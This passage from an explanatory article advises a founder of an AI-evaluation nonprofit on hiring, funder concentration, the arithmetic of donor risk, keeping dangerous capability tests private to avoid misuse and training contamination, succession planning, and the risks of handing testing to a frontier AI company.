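A founder will be tempted to hire somebody she already knows. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that people he knew were much easier to hire than "a random person from the internet". Hiring acquaintances saves time in a field where everybody is in a hurry, but an organisation that hires only its founder's friends will have few possible successors, and they may all overlook the same problems.

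The same few donors also pay for much of the field. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is the main funder of Transformer and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. One of its founders is married to the president of Anthropic, which 80,000 Hours discloses in its review of jobs at companies like Anthropic. A nonprofit that criticises Anthropic might reasonably want some of its money from other sources, though none of this shows that anybody is giving dishonest advice.

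A second funder helps less than it seems to. Suppose one donor provides a nonprofit's whole budget and has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year. If two donors provide half each, with the same risk of withdrawing independently, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but the chance of losing half rises from zero to 18%. The expected loss is still 10% of the budget. So the second donor makes the nonprofit safer only if it could survive for a while on half its income. And if the two donors are friends who take each other's advice, they may well withdraw together.

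Publishing everything can be dangerous. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain useful instructions, so Ines should share it only with people she has reason to trust, such as a government institute with secure computers. Companies may also train their models on published tests, deliberately or by accident, after which a good score shows only that the model has seen the questions. She could publish the method and a few harmless examples and keep the rest secret. This would make her nonprofit harder to replace, but it would also make the tests more useful.

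Handing over also takes time from the people who have the least of it. If only two people at the nonprofit understand the tests, they can't train a successor and examine a new model in the same week. They should do most of the training before either of them decides to leave, when they can choose a quiet month for it.

Giving the work to a frontier company has another drawback, even if its researchers are excellent. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who went through papers looking for anything unflattering. He said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Ines could let a company run her published tests every day, which it can do more cheaply than she can, but she should keep the secret tests and the right to publish their results.
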